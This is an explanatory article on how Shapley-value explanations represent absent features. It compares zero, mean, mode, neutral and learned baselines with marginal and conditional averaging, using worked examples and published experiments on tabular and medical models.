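# How to represent absent features in Shapley explanations: masking, mean imputation and other baselines for tabular, image and text models

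## Shapley values and the question of what "absent" means

A Shapley explanation accounts for a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the input features, which may be columns of a table, patches of an image or words in a sentence. Each feature receives a positive or negative number as its share. Lloyd Shapley proposed the calculation in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to split a joint payoff among players. It became a standard tool for explaining models after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of methods with a widely used software package.

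Calculating Shapley values requires the model's output when some features are absent. Most models cannot run with features missing; a network with ten input columns, for example, needs ten numbers. Every Shapley explanation therefore includes a removal rule, a procedure that turns an input with absent features into one the model can process. The rule may replace absent features with column means, grey patches, mask tokens or random draws from the data, and this choice can change which feature ranks highest.

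### Players, coalitions and orders of arrival

Suppose a company's daily profit depends on which of its employees come to work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use this case to introduce the vocabulary. The employees are players, any set S of them that turns up is a coalition, and the value function v assigns to each coalition the profit it would make. To see what one employee, i, is worth, take a coalition without i, add i, and note the change in profit, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Game theorists call this change i's marginal contribution. It depends on who is already there (a second driver adds little if the company has one van), so the Shapley value is a weighted average over all the coalitions that i could join:

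$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d players and |S| is the number of players in S.

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. There are d! possible orders, and |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of them have exactly the members of S before i, because those members can come in any order among themselves and so can the players who follow i. The Shapley value is therefore i's average marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. With three players, i comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and after only a given other player in a sixth.

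For a model, features take the place of employees. A present feature keeps its value from the input being explained. The explanation method withholds absent features from the model, and v(S) is usually the model's output when only the features in S are present. For example, a hypothetical credit model with two features, income and debt, might give a score of 0.80 with both present, 0.50 with income alone, 0.40 with debt alone and 0.30 with neither. Income raises the score by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.30. Debt raises the score by 0.10 or 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20.

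### What the axioms settle

This way of dividing has four desirable properties. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the value with all features present minus the value with none, which is 0.50 in the credit example. Symmetry means that two features get the same share if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition. The dummy property means that a feature gets zero if it never changes the value of any coalition. Linearity means that if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

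Shapley proved that only one division has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline the argument. Consider very simple games in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of some group T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change anything, so the dummy property gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency together give each of them 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of games like these, and linearity carries the division over to the sum. (Subtracting v(∅) from the value of every coalition brings any other value function into this form without touching the marginal contributions.)

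Shapley values average over the orders in which features are added so that features with the same role get equal credit. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the input, where replacements for absent features are almost always 0. A method that always added the features in the same order would attribute nearly all of the output to the last one, even though all three have the same role.

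The proof takes v as given, and so does the version that Lundberg and Lee rely on. Their theorem is that one method has their preferred properties "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a given way of turning a list of present and absent features into a model input. In the invented credit example, the model supplies only one of the four scores, the 0.80 with both features present. If a different removal rule changed the score with debt alone from 0.40 to 0.60 and left the others the same, income would get 0.20 and debt 0.30. Both explanations satisfy all four axioms for the same model and applicant, but they disagree about which feature mattered more. With ten features, the model determines the value of only one of the 1,024 coalitions.

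The axioms describe v, and need not describe the model. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, built a toy hiring model for a moving company that recommends every male applicant and ignores lifting ability. In their invented population, 90% of applicants are male and every good lifter is male. To explain the recommendation of a man who lifts well, let v(S) be the model's average output among applicants who share his values for the features in S. It is 0.9 with no features present and rises to 1 when lifting ability is present, because being a good lifter implies being male. Lifting ability and being male therefore each get a Shapley value of 0.05. The axioms still hold, because lifting ability does change v. But a reader who took the dummy property to mean that features the model ignores get zero would wrongly conclude that the model uses lifting ability, and would miss that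 it selects on sex alone.

Chen and colleagues point out that every variant satisfies the axioms for its own game. The uniqueness theorem doesn't help in choosing v, but once v is fixed, it still distinguishes the Shapley value from alternatives such as the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally and does not satisfy efficiency. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore go a little far when they describe the many variants as "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

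To fix this, they state the axioms over the model f and add two more. First, changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions. Second, if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, a higher value of that feature must never lower its attribution. Subject to some technical conditions, the only method that satisfies all the axioms is the one that replaces absent features with values from a baseline, a fixed reference input. Their theorem takes the baseline as given, so the user still has to choose it.

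### Writing down v(S)

A model is a function f whose input is a full list of d values, so withholding features requires a different function. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) write this function as F(x, S), where x is an input and S is the coalition of features that are present. They want F to agree with f when every feature is present and to ignore the values of absent features, so that two inputs that match on S give the same result. LIME, a popular earlier explanation method, fails the second requirement on tabular data because it replaces an absent category with one drawn from the *other* categories, so its result still depends on the withheld value.

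The most literal way to obtain F is to train a separate model for each coalition. Some early Shapley methods did this. Ten features would then need 1,024 models, and Chen and colleagues object that the results make an unsatisfying explanation of the original model, since the others are unrelated to it. Most methods keep f and fill the gaps in its input:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\bigl[f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

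A coalition's value is the model's average output when the present features keep their own values $x_S$ and the absent ones are replaced by draws $r_{\bar S}$ from some distribution q. A marginal rule draws replacements from the data without regard to the present features. A conditional rule draws them from their distribution given the present features, so its q changes from one coalition to the next.

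A fixed baseline b, such as a row of zeros or of column means, is the case in which q puts all its probability on b, so v(S) is $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. Merrick and Taly show that if q is the same for every coalition, the Shapley values of the averaged game equal the average of the Shapley values computed against single baselines drawn from q. This follows from linearity. An explanation that averages over a thousand rows of data is therefore an average of a thousand comparisons, each with one row. The result does not cover the conditional rule, because its q changes with the coalition.

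Under this formula, v is f(x) when all features are present and the model's average output on replacements alone when none are. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between these two values. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1 in the input. Against the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 unless both features are present, so each gets ½. Against the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets the full 1. Both answers are correct, but the first compares the input with a case where both features are zero, and the second with a case where only the second feature is.

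Some removal rules change the computation instead of the input. One uses a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the original model's predictions from partial inputs. Another uses attention masking to stop a text model from reading certain tokens. Both rules still produce a number for each coalition of features, so the Shapley formula still applies.

### One way of dividing, several ways of removing

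Covert and colleagues specify an explanation method by three choices: how it removes features, which output it studies, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The output can be the prediction for one input, the error on that input, or the error over a whole data set. The summary can be a Shapley value, but occlusion, a method common for images, removes one feature at a time and records the change, while LIME fits a simple additive model. Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into this scheme. Because the three choices are independent, they could also mix them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

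A table in the shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), lists several methods that differ only in how they remove features. SHAP, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, Quantitative Input Influence (QII) and the 2010 version of the Interactions-based Method for Explanation (IME) all explain the prediction for one input and summarise with the Shapley value. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an absent feature and weights each branch by its share of the data.

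Merrick and Taly applied four of these methods to a second toy hiring model, which recommends only applicants who are male and good lifters. Half of their invented population meets both conditions. The applicant whose result is being explained meets both, so the model outputs 1.

| Method | Source of replacements for absent features | Share of "male" | Share of "good lifter" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
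| SHAP | Their distribution given the present features | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.500 |
| KernelSHAP | The data, regardless of the present features | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| QII | Each feature's own column, independently | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.550 |
| IME (2010) | All possible values with equal probability | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 |

These values are exact, so the differences are not due to sampling error. The model treats its two features alike, but only IME gives them equal credit. KernelSHAP gives more credit to lifting ability because 90% of applicants are male and only 50% are good lifters, so a random replacement is usually "male" but is "good lifter" only half the time. The sums also differ because each rule gives the empty coalition a different value. The even split does not prove that IME's rule is right, since drawing uniformly gives rare and irrelevant inputs as much weight as common ones.

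Exact calculation is usually infeasible for realistic numbers of features. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, samples some of the coalitions, evaluates v on each, and fits a linear model to the results by weighted least squares. The weights are chosen so that if the sample includes every coalition, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. More samples bring the estimate closer to the Shapley values of whichever v the user supplied, but they don't improve v itself. Newer algorithms also take v as given. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which computes Shapley values quickly for value functions built from products, defines its error bound for a fixed v.

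### Withheld values and missing values

In the older, statistical sense, a value is "missing" when nobody recorded it, for example because a patient skipped a blood test or a sensor failed. The analyst may fill the gap before training, often with the column mean, which changes the data that the model learns from. When an explanation method withholds a feature, the value is known and the model is already trained, so the replacement affects v but not f. The two practices are easy to confuse because both can be called "mean imputation". One hospital data set can involve both, if the analyst fills in untaken tests before training and the explainer later withholds results that patients do have.

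*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of filling gaps in the data, from column means to methods that predict each missing value from the other columns. It finds that the choice can change the Shapley values of the resulting model, and that a lower prediction error on test data did not necessarily mean a lower error in the Shapley values. XGBoost, a widely used tree-based learner, can train on data with gaps, but doing so could seriously distort the explanations compared with filling the gaps first.

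## Replacing an absent feature with the mean or another fixed value

The simplest removal rule replaces each absent feature with its value in a fixed baseline b, such as the column means of the training data. The resulting attributions are called baseline Shapley values.

For each coalition S, v(S) is the model's output on a row that takes the features in S from the input x and the rest from b.

With a fixed replacement value, each coalition needs only one run of the model. Chen and colleagues note that v(S) is exact, whereas rules that average over random replacements have to estimate it. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, uses baseline Shapley values because they satisfy axioms that other variants violate.

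### Linear models and the blind spot

Take a linear model, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Adding feature i to a coalition changes one term of the sum, from w_i b_i to w_i x_i, and leaves the others alone:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = w_i x_i - w_i b_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on S. The Shapley value averages this quantity over coalitions, and the average of a constant is the constant, so

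$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - b_i)$$

In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline. People often read w_i x_i as the feature's contribution. Chen and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the baseline to zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression on ten features. The fitted model used only three: body mass index (coefficient 399), blood pressure (4.9) and a blood measurement (291). If a patient's body mass index is 0.05 above the baseline on the data set's scale, its attribution is 399 × 0.05, or about 20 points. The seven unused features have an attribution of zero for every patient.

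The derivation gives two shortcuts for linear models. First, a feature's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, so replacing one feature at a time in the full input gives its Shapley value. This is not guaranteed for complex models, but the shortcut may still work. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared one-column-at-a-time replacement with two Shapley estimates in neural networks trained on relational databases, and the results were often very similar. Second, averaging w_i(x_i − r_i) over draws r_i from the data gives w_i times the difference between x_i and the column mean, so the mean baseline gives the same answer as the marginal rule with much less computation.

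The formula also gives feature i an attribution of zero whenever x_i = b_i. This holds for nonlinear models too, because the hybrid row is the same whether feature i is present or absent. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) raise this problem for yes/no features in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. If "no" is coded as 0, a baseline of zeros gives every "no" an attribution of zero. If a bank's model then rejects an applicant for having no savings account, the explanation will give the missing account no weight. A mean baseline moves the problem to average values, so a person of exactly average height gets an attribution of zero for height.

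Giving zero to features that match the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal with a baseline that matches the applicant on features such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) propose using matching features to save computation. Their method, Pairwise Shapley, explains each input against one real row of the data, so features on which the two rows agree can be left out of the calculation. If 12 of 20 features match, the number of coalitions would fall from about a million to 256, although they have not yet implemented this speed-up.

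A Shapley value of zero can mean that the model ignores the feature or that the feature's value matches the baseline. Readers can't tell which unless they see the baseline.

### When features interact

In a linear model, changing one feature's baseline affects only that feature's attribution. When features interact, it can also change the attributions of other features. For example, the model f = x₁·x₂ outputs 6 at the input (3, 2). The table compares the attributions for this output under a zero baseline and a mean baseline of (1, 4). All the numbers are invented.

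| | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| v(∅), neither present | 0 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| v({1}), only x₁ present | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| v({2}), only x₂ present | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| v({1, 2}), both present | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Attribution of x₁ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 3 | ½(12 − 4) + ½(6 − 2) = 6 |
| Attribution of x₂ | ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 3 | ½(2 − 4) + ½(6 − 12) = −4 |

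The second feature's attribution changes from +3 to −4. Suppose x₁ is the quantity sold, x₂ is the price, and the output is revenue. A price of 2 increases revenue compared with giving the goods away, but reduces it compared with charging the average price of 4. Both attributions are correct, but they would lead a manager to opposite conclusions about the price.

For this model the general formula is

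$$\phi_2 = (x_2 - b_2)\,\frac{x_1 + b_1}{2}$$

The attribution still depends on the distance from the baseline, but the coefficient is now the average of x₁ and its baseline value. If b₁ were 5 instead of 1, the attribution of x₂ would double from −4 to −8 with no change to x₂ or b₂. A badly chosen baseline for one feature can therefore distort the attributions of the features it interacts with.

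### Zeros, means and modes

Many analysts standardise their data before training by subtracting the column mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean of each column becomes zero, so the zero baseline and the mean baseline are the same. Izzo and colleagues describe a vector of zeros as standard practice and note that it coincides with the average when the data are standardised. If only the continuous columns are standardised, however, zero means "average" in those columns and "no", or whichever category has the code 0, in the others.

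If features aren't standardised, the meaning of zero depends on their units and coding. In a linear example from Chen and colleagues, a zero baseline gives a man's gender an attribution of 0 when male is coded as 0 and −10 when male is coded as 1, although the model makes the same predictions. A mean baseline gives the same attribution under either coding, because swapping the codes reverses the signs of both the coefficient and the distance from the mean, and the two reversals cancel.

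Zero may also be a value that the feature cannot take. For networks that predict physical fields, such as the flow of water through porous ground, *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends a mean baseline for quantities like density and permeability, which cannot be zero. Setting absent cells to the sample's mean, unlike setting them to zero, also preserves the sample's total mass when every cell is absent. In tests on two physical systems, though, using the mean instead of zero made no meaningful difference to the measured faithfulness of the explanations.

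Means also work poorly for categorical features. Chen and colleagues observe that the mean of a gender column describes someone half female and half male, who never appears in the data. Integer codes can be worse, because the mean may match an unrelated category. If 0 stands for renting, 1 for owning and 2 for living with parents, the mean of one renter and one person living with parents is 1, the code for owning.

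Models handle fractional values differently depending on their type. A neural network will usually interpolate. A decision tree that splits a yes/no column at 0.5 sends a mean of 0.9 down the same branch as a 1, so the mean baseline is equivalent to the most common value, and everyone who has that value falls into the blind spot. Analysts often turn a category into several yes/no columns, one for each value. If the means of three such columns are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the same kind of tree treats all three as "no", which describes a person who belongs to no category.

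A categorical feature can be replaced with its mode, or most common value, which is always a real category. shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values, uses the mean for numerical features and the mode for categorical ones unless the user supplies a baseline. In an example from its documentation, the rows (1, 2, a), (2, 3, a) and (2, 4, b) give a baseline of about (1.67, 3, a). The package treats text as categorical, but it averages categories stored as numbers unless the user flags them as categorical. Even with correct flags, the baseline can combine values that never occur together, because the package summarises each column separately.

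### Choosing the constant with the model in mind

The maximum distance baseline addresses the blind spot by using the row of the data that is furthest from the input, measured by the sum of the absolute differences over all features. Most features will then differ from their baseline values, although the furthest row can still match the input on one or two features. Izzo and colleagues object that this makes the explanation depend on which rows the data set contains. The furthest row is also likely to be an outlier, and two applicants may get different baselines, which makes their attributions hard to compare.

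Izzo and colleagues propose a neutral baseline, based on the decision that the model supports. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whose predicted probability of default is above 0.5. A prediction of exactly 0.5, which Izzo and colleagues call the neutrality value, favours neither decision. They look for a baseline at which the model outputs this value, so that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the threshold.

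Many inputs give an output of 0.5, so the method needs a way to choose among them. For a model with a single layer, it uses one number p between 0 and 1. Each feature with a positive weight takes its p-th quantile (the value that a fraction p of the data falls below), and each feature with a negative weight takes its (1 − p)-th quantile. As p rises from 0 to 1, every feature moves from the value that lowers the output most to the value that raises it most. The output changes continuously, so it must pass through 0.5 if the model can produce 0.5. The search raises p in small steps until the output is close enough.

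In an invented example, a model gives log-odds of default of 2z₁ − z₂ + 1, where z₁ and z₂ are standardised, normally distributed features. The mean baseline (0, 0) gives log-odds of 1, a probability of 0.73, so explanations that use it compare each applicant with a typical case that the lender would reject. The neutral baseline (−⅓, ⅓), at about the 37th percentile of z₁ and the 63rd of z₂, gives log-odds of zero.

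The existence proof assumes continuous features, so it does not cover yes/no or categorical columns, and it applies only to one layer. For networks with several layers, the method works backwards from the output and solves the problem separately for each node. It then uses all the resulting baselines, and the amount of computation needed grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

Izzo and colleagues compared the neutral baseline with zero, average and maximum distance baselines and with random draws from the data. They used 100 synthetic data sets with five independent features and one data set of credit card defaults with 23 features. As they removed features, the size of the log-odds fell steadily to zero on both kinds of data only with the neutral baseline. This result is partly guaranteed, because a neutral baseline gives log-odds of zero by definition. They also replaced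 the highest-ranked features with their averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance dropped. Random draws did best on the synthetic data and the neutral baseline did best on the credit data, so the evidence that the neutral baseline ranks features better is weak. Its clearer advantage is that a lender can read the attributions as reasons why a prediction is above or below the threshold.

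Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) learn the baseline from the model in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. They break the values v(S) down into patterns, which are sets of features with an effect that appears only when all of them are present. For two features, the joint effect is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Each pattern's effect is split equally among its features, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares.

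With the zero baseline, the revenue model has a single pattern in which price and quantity together contribute 6, and each gets half. With the mean baseline (1, 4), it has three patterns: quantity alone contributes 8, price alone −2 and the pair −4. Splitting the pair's −4 equally gives quantity 8 − 2 = 6 and price −2 − 2 = −4. Ren and colleagues regard the extra patterns as errors. They argue that replacing a feature should remove the patterns that contain it and create no new ones, so the best baseline leaves the fewest patterns with a noticeable effect. They call the patterns "causal", but the patterns describe how the model responds to altered inputs and need not correspond to causes in the world.

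Checking every pattern is impractical with many features. Ren and colleagues prove that, in models built from products like this one, a wrong baseline splits one large pattern into many smaller ones. Their algorithm therefore uses gradient descent to adjust the baseline and reduce the effects of features in small coalitions.

On 100 randomly generated functions whose best baseline values were known to be 0 or 1, 98 to 99% of the values the algorithm learned were on the correct side of 0.5. On a set of arithmetic functions, the learned baseline gave correct Shapley values for all features, compared with 83% of features for zeros and 73% for means. On 20 handwritten digits, means left or created far fewer patterns than zeros, while on 20 small colour photographs zeros did slightly better than means. The learned baseline did better than both on each set of images.

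The correct baselines for the arithmetic functions were chosen by the same principle of fewest patterns that the algorithm uses. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can find such baselines, but they can't show that these baselines are what "absent" should mean. A manager who wants to know why revenue differs from that of an average product has good reason to prefer (6, −4), even though it takes three patterns to produce. For real data, there are no known correct baselines to compare with. In a model of census incomes, the learned baseline gave occupation more weight than marital status, which Ren and colleagues call "somewhat consistent with our life experience". But the explanation is meant to describe the model, which might really have relied on marital status.

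### Experiments on tabular data

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular data sets, using four attribution methods, two of them from the SHAP family. The data sets covered physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and criminal reoffending, and had between 11 and 561 features. They scored each explanation by replacing its highest-ranked features with random noise and measuring how far the model's F1 score fell. A steep fall suggests that those features were important to the model's predictions.

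No baseline was best in every case. Constants, blurred inputs, inputs with added Gaussian noise and averages over training data generally did well. Maximum distance baselines and values drawn uniformly from each feature's range often did little or no better than a random baseline. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the closer they are to the distribution of the data. That would explain both weak results, because the row furthest from the input may be an outlier and uniform draws ignore how common each value is. The results can't be used to tell whether zero or the mean is better, because the continuous columns were standardised, which made their mean zero. Haug and colleagues left out the neutral baseline because they knew of no open-source implementation.

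Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared the zero and mean baselines in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a study of eight Shapley variants on five data sets about credit, income, maternal health and fraud. The zero baseline did better in automated tests. When they removed features in order of importance, its deletion score was 0.11, against 0.19 for the mean (lower is better). They then showed explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who carried out 3,735 case reviews. The odds that a reviewer called an explanation clear were higher for the mean baseline (slightly above average) than for the zero baseline (about 43% below average). The mean baseline also raised the odds of greater confidence by about half compared with no explanation, but neither baseline made decisions more accurate.

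Xu and colleagues measured how much the removal rule changes the value assigned to a square foot of housing, a number people can interpret. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on home sales in King County, Washington. Its median error on later sales was 10.6%. They computed Shapley values for pairs of homes under seven existing removal rules, then divided the difference in floor area's attribution by the difference in floor area. The table gives the results for these rules and one version of Pairwise Shapley on 500 random pairs.

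| Replacement for absent features | Mean, $ per sq ft | Standard deviation | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 95 | 250 | 0.08 |
| Column means or medians | 149 | 214 | not given |
| TreeSHAP's weighting of branches | 158 | 235 | 0.19 |
| Uniform draws from each feature's range | 170 | 264 | 0.21 |
| Marginal rule, 100 training rows | 172 | 239 | 1.83 |
| Conditional rule | 234 | 244 | 1.71 |
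| Marginal rule, 10 cluster centres | 260 | 270 | 2.74 |
| Pairwise Shapley, one comparable home | 189 | 139 | 0.08 |

The paper describes the second rule as using means in one place and medians in another. The highest of the seven existing figures is nearly three times the lowest, for the same model and the same homes. All seven distributions differ by more than chance would explain. The two marginal rows should estimate much the same quantity but are $88 apart, so the way a tool summarises its background data can matter as much as the choice of rule. The model contains no true price per square foot to compare these figures with. But a house of zero square feet is far outside the model's training data, which is a reason to distrust the first row.

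Pairwise Shapley gives less scattered values than the other rules, partly because Xu and colleagues calculate them differently. Pairwise Shapley explains the difference between two homes directly, whereas for the other rules they explain each home separately, with its own interactions, and subtract one explanation from the other. They also report that Pairwise Shapley always gives zero to features that have the same value in both homes, but every baseline method does this when the other home is the reference.

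### The baseline as half of a question

Merrick and Taly want the user to choose references that suit the question and to read the attributions relative to them, whereas several explanation methods look for a neutral, "informationless" baseline. Merrick and Taly draw on psychological research suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. On this view, baseline Shapley values explain why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the reference. A student who asks why grading software gave an essay a B+ probably wants to know why it was not an A−, so the right references are essays that got an A−, rather than the class average.

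They tested the idea on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When this applicant was compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When the comparison was only with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, these features got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts mattered most both times. Each figure is an average of many ordinary baseline comparisons, one for each reference. The first explanation would have implied that income and credit score played no part, because it included comparisons with other rejected applicants.

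Pairwise Shapley compares each input with a single reference. Xu and colleagues copy how estate agents value a home, by finding a similar one that sold recently and adjusting for the differences. The reference is a real house, so a buyer can check the stated differences against it. In one example, the home is 430 square feet smaller than the reference, which lowers the predicted price by $27,000, and its traffic noise rating is two units lower, which raises the price by $38,000.

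The contrastive view explains why different baselines give different answers: each corresponds to a different question. This addresses the complaint that baselines are arbitrary, but it does much less to justify using the mean. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* tells users of Amazon's explanation tool that explanations are "typically contrastive", and its sample code then sets the baseline to the column means of the test data. The SHAP values can still be computed, but nobody would ask why the model treated this applicant differently from someone with 1.7 children who is 60% a homeowner.

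The model's output for such a row can also be unlike its output for any real row. Suppose the averages in the revenue example, (1, 4), came from two products with quantities and prices of (0, 8) and (2, 0). Neither product earns anything, but the model gives the average row a revenue of 4, and the attributions of 6 and −4 explain the difference from that figure. The objection is much weaker when the features are continuous, the model is close to linear and the average row looks like an ordinary case, as it might for blood pressure and weight. It is strongest for tables with mostly categorical features and for features that depend on each other.

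A real reference row fixes only part of this. If the input and the reference differ in k features, the calculation uses 2^k rows, and only those two are sure to be real. The others are hybrids, such as a house with a cottage's floor area and its reference's six bedrooms. Choosing a similar reference helps, because fewer features differ and the differences are smaller. Xu and colleagues found that attributions more often had the expected sign, such as more space raising the price, as the two homes became more alike. When only one feature differs, there are no hybrids, and that feature gets the whole difference in price. However, unusual inputs may have no similar reference, and these are often the ones people most want explained.

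An explainer can also hide discrimination by choosing a convenient reference. Merrick and Taly's toy hiring model recommends every man and no woman. If the reference for a successful male applicant is another man, the two outputs are equal, both features get zero, and nothing suggests that the model discriminates. If the reference is a woman, sex gets the full attribution of 1. Sundararajan and Najmi advise matching the baseline to the applicant on features that cannot change. This gives a rejected applicant a practical list of things to improve, but it also means that age always gets zero, even if age was the reason for the rejection. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore choose references that differ from the applicant in the protected attribute, and anyone who publishes baseline attributions should publish the baseline with them.

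## Averaging over many replacement values

Mean imputation replaces each absent feature with its average and runs the model once. The alternative is to run the model on many different replacements and average the outputs. The two methods give the same result for a linear model, but different results for most other models. Researchers have argued for years about whether the replacements should come from the whole data set or only from rows that fit the features that are present.

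### The mean of the inputs and the mean of the outputs

The revenue model f = x₁·x₂ shows why the order matters. Suppose the background data, again invented, consist of two products with (quantity, price) values of (0, 0) and (2, 8). The column means are (1, 4), so the mean baseline is the same as before. The table gives both explanations for the output of 6 at (3, 2).

| | Mean imputation | Marginal rule |
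|---|---|---|
| v(∅), neither present | 1 × 4 = 4 | ½(0 × 0) + ½(2 × 8) = 8 |
| v({1}), only x₁ present | 3 × 4 = 12 | ½(3 × 0) + ½(3 × 8) = 12 |
| v({2}), only x₂ present | 1 × 2 = 2 | ½(0 × 2) + ½(2 × 2) = 2 |
| v({1, 2}), both present | 6 | 6 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 6 | 4 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −4 | −6 |

The two methods give different values only for the empty coalition. When one feature is present, the output is a fixed number times the other feature, so the mean of the outputs equals the output at the mean. When both are absent, the values differ because the product with the larger quantity also has the higher price. The average revenue of the two products is 8, but the average quantity times the average price is 4. The difference is the covariance of the two columns, and averaging gives each feature a Shapley value lower by half that amount than mean imputation does.

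Column means contain no information about which values occur together. If the two products were (0, 8) and (2, 0), mean imputation would still give (6, −4). But neither product would earn anything, so the marginal rule would start from 0 instead of 8 and give (8, −2).

The marginal attributions are also averages of the attributions against each single row. These are (3, 3) against (0, 0) and (5, −15) against (2, 8), which average to (4, −6). The −6 for price therefore combines a small positive attribution relative to a free product with a large negative one relative to an expensive product.

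A single feature can produce the same gap if the model is not linear in it. For example, a model might output 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for everyone else, in a population where half the people are 20 and half are 70. The model outputs 0 at the mean age of 45, but its mean output is 0.5.

Averaging outputs takes more computation. A background of a thousand rows requires a thousand model runs for each coalition, so analysts usually take a sample. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate, and that clustering can help a small sample cover the data. However, using cluster centres partly reintroduces mean imputation, because each centre is an average of rows. This may partly explain why the estimated value of floor area in King County was $260 per square foot with ten cluster centres and $172 with a hundred real rows.

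The gap also appears in medical data. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied neural networks that predict whether a person with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. The inputs form six groups, four of them costly to obtain: brain MRI, amyloid PET scans, spinal fluid tests and genotype. For 307 people with complete records, Kamalov hid every combination of the four costly groups and filled in the hidden values in five ways. Kamalov then measured "phantom attribution", the share of the total absolute attribution that goes to groups whose real values the model did not receive.

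When Kamalov filled the gaps with training means, the phantom attribution depended on the reference. It was zero if the Shapley calculation also represented absent groups by their means, and 17.8% if it drew them from a background sample of participants. It was zero in the first case because the filled-in value equals the baseline value, which is the blind spot of fixed baselines. With a background sample, adding the group replaces a spread of real values with their mean, which changes the average output of a nonlinear network. A linear model would give zero under both references, apart from sampling error, so the 17.8% comes from the difference between the network's output for the mean input and its average output over the real values.

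With the mean reference, filling gaps with means had zero phantom attribution and looked like the best of the five methods. Kamalov calls that zero an artefact. With the background sample, the same method was the second worst. The other four methods had phantom attribution under both references. The lowest of these was the method that adds a flag to mark missing values, with 11.8% under the mean reference and 11.7% under the background sample.

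### Ignoring or using the features that are present

The marginal rule and the conditional rule both average outputs, but they draw the absent features from different distributions:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

X is a random row of the data, and x is the input being explained. If a person's height is present and their weight and shoe size are absent, the marginal rule takes weight and shoe size from anyone in the data, while the conditional rule takes them only from people of that height. Under both rules, the weight and shoe size come from the same person, so the marginal rule removes only the dependence between absent and present features. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold".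 The manifold is the region where real data lie.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the conditional rule as a filtering procedure. It starts with all the rows, and each time a feature joins the coalition, it removes the rows whose value for that feature differs from the explained input's. The value of the coalition is the model's average output on the remaining rows.

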